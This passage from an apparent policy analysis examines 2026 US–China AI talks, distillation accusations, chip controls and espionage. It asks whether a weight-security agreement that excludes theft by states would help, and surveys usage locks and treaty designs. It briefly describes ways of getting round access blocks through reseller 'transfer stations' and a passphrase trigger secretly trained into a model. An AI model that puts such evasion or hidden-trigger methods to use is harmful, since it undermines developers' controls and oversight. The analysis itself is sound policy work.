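China confirmed much less. On 19 May foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. He mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had also said that the United States would apply its own best practices and values to AI and "roll those out to the world". China was unlikely to endorse that, which may be one reason Guo kept his statement general.

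### The September agreement

Four months passed before the two sides agreed on anything more specific. The September talks were to be the first AI dialogue between the two governments under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Shortly before the talks, Bessent said he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected the talks to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) also reports that the administration was flatly rejecting calls from AI companies to slow development.

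On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". When Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington four days later, he proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". This is fairly close to Bessent's aim in May, but it does not specify who the misusers might be.

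The two governments then published almost identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both said they would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange by November, and create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. These are the firmest commitments from the talks. Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

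The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's text calls it AI throughout. Although the name itself hardly matters, the mismatch is a good reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one government has reported.

As soon as the US–China dialogue was created, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

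### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and to keep human judgment in command of the technology. The incident channel, which he described as still to come, would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, argued in general terms for cooperation on AI governance at the same event.

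Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Trump's account, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had made a more definite agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called it one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The AsiaOne article quotes no Chinese official confirming this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

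| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue between the governments on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's stated aim in May | Xi spoke in September of guarding against "misuse or malicious use" |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent expects it | The September text speaks of "risks and benefits" |
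| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent says the presidents agreed | No Chinese confirmation quoted |

### Whether weights are on the agenda

The incident channel is the most likely way for weight security to enter the talks. If a criminal gang stole the weights of a leading American model, it could use them against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, so the US would have an obvious reason to alert China. But the company might not notice the theft, or might not tell its government. Sending an alert would also reveal to Chinese intelligence that somebody outside the company had a copy worth finding, and it would be useless if Chinese intelligence had stolen the weights itself.

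Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested that the two governments agree on "red lines" for several dangers, including the theft of models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. The first topics they propose are cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could cause catastrophic accidents. They also suggest discussing how to "harden attack surfaces", which could include protecting weights, but do not make it a priority.

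Chinese companies' practice of publishing their model weights complicates the aim Bessent stated in May. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all Chinese models are open source, so a terrorist group can download one without stealing anything. If the aim covered those models, China could help most by stopping its companies from publishing the most dangerous ones. Nuclear treaty negotiators never had to deal with this problem, because no government with plutonium makes it freely available.

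MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China to restrict open models. They argue that Beijing would see this as a way to hold back Chinese companies, and that the United States has no such restrictions itself and officially encourages open models. They propose that the two countries work together to make open models safer, which is an unsolved problem because users can remove the developer's controls. Their advice is sensible diplomacy, but if it were followed, an agreement to keep models from non-state actors would mainly protect American ones.

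### Copying a model through its answers

Two weeks before the Washington summit, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends another model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. AI companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model.

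The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believe that since at least late 2024 these firms have drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges. They say this broke the American companies' terms of use.

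American companies restrict access from China, so the firms allegedly bought it through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". They spread their requests across several providers and switched automatically to another when one blocked them. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk. The agencies say that Moonshot AI used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that distillation was the core of the six firms' strategy.

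None of this is theft of weights. The American weights stayed on their owners' servers, and the Chinese firms got only answers. The practical differences are large:

| | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | Answers to train on, and eventually an imitation | The model itself |
| What the copier still needs | A model of its own and the computing power to train it | Enough computing power to run the model |
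| What the owner can see | Every question, though perhaps not who is really asking | Possibly nothing |
| What the owner can do | Close accounts, or give suspected copiers worse answers | Nothing, once the file has gone |

Even SL5 security would not stop distillation, because a company has to give customers its model's outputs. A rule against stealing weights would not forbid distillation either. But Anthropic expects weight theft to become more tempting as companies make distillation harder.

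Some of the advisory's details are careless. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These slips don't disprove the main accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made it, though both compete with the accused firms.

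The agencies made a more cautious claim about the Chinese government, writing that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than saying that officials ordered or helped them. Even the 2015 pledge on trade secrets would not clearly forbid officials from merely knowing what the firms were doing.

China rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. She also called for more cooperation, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The talks still went ahead in New York less than two weeks later.

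### Chips and spies

The two governments kept their most serious disputes about AI out of the published agreements. One is over American export controls on the advanced chips used to train and run large models. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip, but Bessent said such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disagreement remained unresolved.

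Keeping chips separate from the AI talks may be hard, since the same officials handle both. A May commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks. It predicted that the talks would lean towards trade and make progress on export controls as well as on AI.

The United States has also kept its strongest models from China. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could fix their software, but none was Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the limits on Fable but still restricts the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. American policy therefore treats China both as a country to keep the models from and as a partner in keeping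 them from others.

Spying is the other subject missing from the published results. In August the US Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American infrastructure. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation and accused the NSA of attacking China's national time service (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). On 11 September China's commerce ministry threatened action under the Counter-Espionage Law against American spying on Chinese companies (China Daily, 2026, *China firmly against US espionage activities*).

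In July, Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, but the published sentences on AI don't mention it. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the allegations did not come up when Trump and Xi met.

### Supporters and sceptics

MacCarthy and Schonander support the talks because they have only modest goals for them. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, regardless of what the other did. Their example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each government wanted that rule for its own reasons, so neither needed to trust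 the other to keep it.

This approach suits protection against criminals because a government gains from keeping its own companies' models away from them even if its rival is careless. It can do little about espionage, because a country that stopped spying on its rival's AI companies would gain little unless the rival stopped too. Getting both to stop would require the kind of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

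In July, former American officials offered a more self-interested reason for the talks, arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American weapons scientists learned a good deal from visits to Chinese laboratories in the 1990s. China would presumably use the AI talks in the same way, which helps explain why some American politicians distrust them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told the news site Semafor that a dialogue would probably "involve intellectual property theft". Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue.

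Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, makes the most detailed sceptical case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article. He agrees that both countries would suffer if a non-state actor used AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks China's government cares more about catching up with the United States, and sees safety talks as a chance to get technology. His main evidence is the only previous round of talks, held in Geneva in 2024, where the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

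MacCarthy and Schonander give the same account but blame a mismatch between the delegations, which both sides could correct next time. Both explanations come from Americans, and one meeting is too little evidence to tell which is right.

McGuire also argues that China has a poor record on arms control and that nobody could verify an agreement on AI safety. He proposes holding narrow talks while tightening chip controls enough to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then feel vulnerable and have a reason to bargain seriously.

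Later events fit parts of both arguments. China agreed to the incident channel and kept talking while the United States tightened its chip controls, so pressure did not end the dialogue. But it also did not lead China to publicly commit to limiting AI or protecting weights. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was building its own chip industry. Chinese commentators had predicted that further controls would encourage that industry. If it succeeds, export controls will give the United States less leverage.

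McGuire compares AI to nuclear weapons, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build them. That is a good argument against selling China better chips, but a weaker one against sharing ways to prevent theft, since American scientists later spent two decades helping Russia guard its weapons material.

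## Would a weight security agreement work if it left out theft by states?

Any agreement between the United States and China to protect model weights is still hypothetical. If it followed the nuclear treaties, each government would make its AI developers guard their weights well enough to stop criminals and terrorists, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The two governments would share security methods and warn each other of thefts, but neither would promise to restrain its own spies. Such an agreement could make it much harder for a gang to get a leading model, but it would do nothing directly about theft by states, which are the most capable thieves.

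### What both governments want

Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group gets help making a biological weapon. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, explained why in an interview with Lawfare, a website about law and national security. He called chemical and biological weapons "poor man's atom bombs", which tempt rogue actors far more than superpowers.

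A shared interest does not always require an agreement. A July commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes, as MacCarthy and Schonander do, that each country act for its own sake, whatever the other does. But a gang that steals a model from a careless Chinese company can use it against American hospitals, so each country benefits from better security in the other. Competition is another reason to act together. Brundage points out that extra security slows down a company that adopts it alone. An American law could require the same security of every American company, but only an agreement would also bind their Chinese competitors.

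Enforcement might also be easier than in most industries. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that few organisations in either country matter for training advanced models, and that those few are still close to the state. But a company close to its government is also well placed to receive what that government's spies steal.

The more serious problem is that criminals may not need to steal weights. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, which builds on remarks at unofficial US–China talks, says that anyone can use frontier models for a few hundred dollars. A thief's main advantage over a paying customer is freedom from monitoring and from the model's refusals. Open-weight models offer much of that freedom at no charge, and The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments both want such models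 to flourish.

A rule against theft would therefore protect only closed models, and only until someone published an equally capable one, which may take just months. Those months can still be valuable. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it gave selected organisations time to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals could use a model like it.

### Whether SL3 leads to SL4

Supporters can also argue that defences against criminals are the first steps towards defences against states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible path that begins with companies telling their government how they protect weights. The requirements would become stricter as models improved, and companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. Belfield expects the early rules to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise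 standards.

Some defenses against criminals also work against states. A limit on outgoing data slows a state's spies as much as a criminal gang, and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights applies to an employee whether a gang or a state is paying them. But reaching SL4 requires redesigning systems as well as adding to them. RAND wrote in 2024 that adequate security would require companies to start investing immediately, and to invest well beyond what they would by default.

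The nuclear record gives little reason to expect the same progress in a treaty. Governments took 36 years to extend the physical protection convention from international transport to civilian sites, and in the process they made its implicit military exclusion explicit and added an exception for armed forces. Belfield's argument applies much better to the companies' defences than to the agreement's scope.

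### The thief's copy

A government that steals a model has to store it, and criminals might then steal that copy. The original owner can't control how well the government guards it. So even if American officials assumed that China would steal American weights, they would still want China to protect the stolen copies from criminals. Chinese officials could reason the same way about their own companies' models.

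An example with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. In a given year, criminals have a 10% chance of stealing a lab's weights, and an agreement cuts this to 3%. A rival state has a 30% chance with or without the agreement. The two risks are independent.

Without the agreement, the chance that nobody steals from the lab is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. With the agreement, it is 0.97 × 0.7, or about 68%. The agreement therefore lowers the chance of at least one theft only from 37% to about 32%.

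Now suppose that criminals also have the same 10% chance of stealing the rival's copy, if the rival has one. Without the agreement, they steal the weights from the lab 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, they succeed only if the rival has stolen the weights and they steal the rival's copy, which adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.7%. Their total chance is 12.7%.

With the agreement, the same calculation gives 3% plus 0.97 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 5.9%. If the agreement also protects the rival's copy, so that criminals have only a 3% chance of stealing it, the total falls to 3.9%.

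| Invented example, chances in one year | No agreement | Agreement protects only the lab | Agreement also protects the rival's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals rob the lab | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Rival state robs the lab | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| At least one theft from the lab | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| Criminals get the weights from either place | 12.7% | 5.9% | 3.9% |

The agreement looks nearly useless in the third row, which counts a theft by a gang and a theft by a state as equally bad. The risk falls by more than half in the last row, which matters most to someone who mainly fears a terrorist with an unrestricted model, but it doesn't change in the second row, which matters most to someone who mainly fears a rival's army. Over five years at these rates, the chance that criminals steal from the lab at least once would fall from 41% to 14%, while the chance that the rival state does would stay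 at 83%.

The result depends heavily on two of the guesses. The first is the cut from 10% to 3%. Nobody has measured how much SL3 defences reduce theft. The second is how well the rival guards its copy. If criminals had only a 1% chance against a spy agency, the agreement would cut their total chance from 10.3% to 3.3%, and extending it to the rival's copy would hardly matter. But a government that passed the model to dozens of companies and contractors would give criminals many more places to steal it from.

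Dave Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that less capable attackers could steal weights from leading labs unless AI comes to favour attackers heavily (*Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a set of forum posts). If he is right, 10% is too high and the agreement addresses a small problem. But the recent reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so capable gangs must be close to succeeding.

Protecting a rival's stolen copy of the weights would be difficult because no government will declare a file that it stole. Negotiators could follow Security Council resolution 1540, which obliges governments to secure the nuclear materials they have, regardless of where they came from. A government could then protect a stolen model without admitting to the theft, though nobody else could check that it had done so. The agreement would also need to cover intelligence agencies, since they are likely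 to hold the stolen copy and a military exclusion might well leave them out.

### One model with civilian and military users

Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy often argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. This difference matters for a military exclusion because the same weights can serve civilian and military users at once. A kilogram of plutonium is either in a warhead or in a civilian store, but a company can run one copy of a model for the public and give another to the army. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, notes that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI work with defence contractors.

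The effect of an exclusion would depend on its wording:

| Possible wording | Company's copy | Army's copy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes any model used for military purposes | Excluded | Excluded | One defence contract could remove a leading model from the agreement |
| Excludes copies that armed forces hold | Covered | Excluded | A thief needs only one copy |
| Excludes data centres that serve armed forces | Excluded if the data centre also has a military customer | Excluded | Many shared cloud data centres could drop out |
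| Excludes nothing, but allows no inspection of military systems | Covered | Covered | Other governments must take the army's word for its security |

The amended physical protection convention excludes material used for military purposes and any facility that holds it. Copying both exclusions would combine the first and third rows, which might leave very little to protect.

The second wording is the easiest to defend, because armed forces probably guard copies on classified networks better than a company guards the same model while serving it to millions of customers. But further training would often have slightly altered the military copy, and negotiators would have to decide whether it was still the same model.

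In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes classifying the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with government-audited data centres and security clearances for staff. That might be the best protection against spies, but it would also give a government grounds to argue that its most dangerous models were military and therefore outside the agreement.

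### When the other party is the likeliest thief

Critics of an agreement limited to criminals say it would bring together the governments most likely to steal weights from each other. The Cipher Brief's article is mainly about China, whose armed forces already use American open-source models and would probably use stolen ones too. Its main concern is unreleased models, especially those that help to automate AI research, because they could help the thief build the next generation. Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American labs, and calls leaving companies to face a state alone "a recipe for failure".

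Lohn (2026) told a US commission on China in April that many AI developers are newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Their business also depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. Lohn lists recruiting experts among China's methods, and an SL3 limit on outgoing data would do little to stop that.

Security specialists have similar priorities. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security most needs. Their first choice was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems. The report discloses that several of its authors work for security firms that could profit from its recommendations. But those firms would gain less from this recommendation than from the ones on testing and auditing.

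The critics are probably right that states are the most dangerous thieves. An agreement that left out theft by states would therefore miss the greater danger, but that doesn't mean it would add to it. Each government could still defend its companies against the other's spies, and rivals have cooperated while spying on each other before. China, for example, let Los Alamos send intelligence analysts to its nuclear test site. Most of these critics are Americans writing about Chinese theft, while the Chinese government makes its own accusations against the NSA.

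### What sharing defences gives away

If American experts taught Chinese companies to protect their weights, those companies might become harder for American intelligence to watch. The experts might also reveal weaknesses in their own systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines risks of this kind. Inspectors checking a data centre could learn what hardware it uses and where it is vulnerable, and a joint development partner could insert a hidden backdoor.

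They still think rivals could work together on standards for protecting weights. Countries already agree on international standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own versions secret. A standard for weights could likewise specify what a system must achieve and let each company decide how. For jointly built tools, they suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, so a backdoor would be harder to hide.

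Their nuclear example is more encouraging than the American refusal to help China with warhead locks. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for such locks with the Soviet Union. These locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, which fits Ding's finding that complex security technology takes more trust to share.

Defences against criminals are the easiest to share. RAND published its recommended measures in 2024, so Chinese companies can already read them. Defences against states depend much more on secret knowledge of how the best hackers work. A standard set at RAND's security level 3 (SL3) would also do little to limit either government's spying, because it isn't meant to keep out their best teams. Leaving out theft by states therefore helps the agreement, since Washington would be much less willing to accept a standard that kept American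 spies out of Chinese labs.

### False comfort

An agreement could also persuade people that weights were safe when they were not. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States to hold talks with China but sign no agreement, citing the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as warnings. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and kept developing biological weapons in secret.

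A weight security agreement that left out theft by states could mislead people even if everyone complied with it. A minister could say that the treaty protected advanced AI, and a company could cite its compliance as a reason not to pay for SL4. Some governments already make a similar mistake about the accounts they keep for IAEA inspectors.

Careful drafting could reduce the danger. The agreement could state that SL3 does not stop the most capable states, and each government could commit to a separate national plan for defending its companies against them. The American reactor rules of the 1960s included no such commitment. It is hard to predict whether governments would fund such a plan after signing. R Street's main fear is instead that talks will drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. That fear applies less to a rule about guarding weights than to one about training models.

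### Locks that make a stolen model useless

Governments could avoid arguing about who the thief is by making stolen weights hard to use. A usage lock ties a model to a secret key or to particular chips, so that a copied file does not work properly anywhere else. Researchers have proposed several kinds:

- **Missing values.** *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free (2025)* describes finding a small set of weights that affect the model strongly and altering them. The key is a list of their positions and correct values. Without it the model is unusable, and writing the values back restores it.
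- **Scrambled calculations.** *LLA* (2025) adds steps that shuffle the numbers passing through the model. A small unit on the AI chip uses the key to correct the shuffling, and a wrong key makes the model perform much worse.
- **Approved chips.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor in a tamper-proof case to each AI chip. It would encrypt the weights before they left the device, and could allow only named devices to decrypt them.
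- **A third party's key.** Under a scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), researchers could train and test a model, but could not use it outside an authorised environment until an oversight body granted a key.

With the first two kinds, the secret to protect is a short key that fits in an email, instead of a huge file. This is an improvement only if the key stays inside a chip that neither employees nor hackers can read. A thief could also try to repair a locked model by training it further, which the LLA design tries to prevent.

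A lock works the same way against a gang and a spy agency, but the spy agency is better equipped to open the chip. The proposal for approved chips therefore requires hardware that resists tampering by states, though it notes that early versions may have to compromise on security. If a state broke a lock, it would have an unlocked copy of the weights, which criminals could steal and run.

The main diplomatic problem is who controls the keys. In the approved-chips proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. China would be very unlikely to let an American agency decide which Chinese models could run. It might accept locks if each country controlled those on its own models, especially if the design was public and Chinese engineers could check it for backdoors. Gekker and colleagues' experts included a tamper-proof module for storing weights among their ten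 most important priorities. None of these locks would stop a company's staff from misusing a model they were authorised to run.

Banerjee mentions a cheaper way to help identify a stolen model. The developer secretly trains its model to respond to a particular passphrase, then tries the phrase on any suspicious model. This cannot prevent a theft or expose a stolen model that stays inside an intelligence agency, but it might show that a rival's commercial product was a copy.

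### Treaties that try to handle states

Some researchers have designed agreements in which the main concern is that the other government will cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a promise about AI. To monitor how a country uses a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy. One way to ensure this is to keep the weights inside a few very secure data centres and watch those closely.

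If anyone copied the weights elsewhere, the monitoring would miss that copy. The security therefore has to stop both foreign spies and the owner's own government. The other side must also see enough of the security to believe in it, without learning how to defeat it. American and Russian scientists faced much the same problem with their plutonium machine. Scher and Thiergart list securing weights among the tasks that must start early because they could take years. They also note that very strong weight security, combined with chip controls, might keep the United States so far ahead that it would not need an international agreement.

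Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their treaty would ban the largest training runs and allow intermediate-sized runs only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

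The draft protects weights from the inspectors, who may not take data or storage devices out of the building, but gives much less protection against the governments that send them. It lists "cyber" capabilities among the permitted ways to check compliance, and its commentary says the arrangement should not hamper existing intelligence gathering. A government could therefore describe breaking into a rival's lab as verification.

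The treaty's technical body could also ask for a copy of any monitored model, including the finished version. The draft requires the body to "maintain robust security practices", but its store of models from many countries would be an obvious target. The ban on large training runs would reduce the damage from a theft, because the stored models would be less capable than those companies could otherwise build. The drafters admit that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

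### Deterrence that depends on spying

Hendrycks took a different position in a 2025 strategy written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's AI project, by hacking or, in the extreme case, by bombing, if it fears the rival is trying to dominate through superintelligence. Each side knows the other could do this, so neither should try to dominate. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

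The threat works only if each government can find out what the other is building. Spying helps them do this, so perfect security against states would weaken deterrence. A government that could not see into a rival's project would not know when to act and might attack too early out of fear. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities.

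"Superintelligence Strategy" calls for governments to secure model weights, but as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. It relies mainly on deterrence against rival superpowers. It thus offers a reason for excluding state adversaries that nuclear negotiators never gave, which is that some vulnerability to the other side's spies keeps the peace.

Other advocates of deterrence want to deter the sabotage itself. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted grouped theft and sabotage as things to prevent. In another proposal that Hatz summarises, states would threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. A government could not easily threaten to punish this kind of attack while keeping it available for its own use.

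Spying for deterrence can also make it harder to keep AI from terrorists. If a spy brings home a rival's weights, rather than just the size of its training run, criminals have another copy to steal. In the invented example, an unprotected copy held by the spying state nearly doubles the chance that criminals get the model, from 3% to 5.9%. Governments that accepted spying on each other's AI projects would still have reason to agree not to copy the weights. That promise would be hard to check, because a spy with enough access to watch a project closely may also be able to copy the model.
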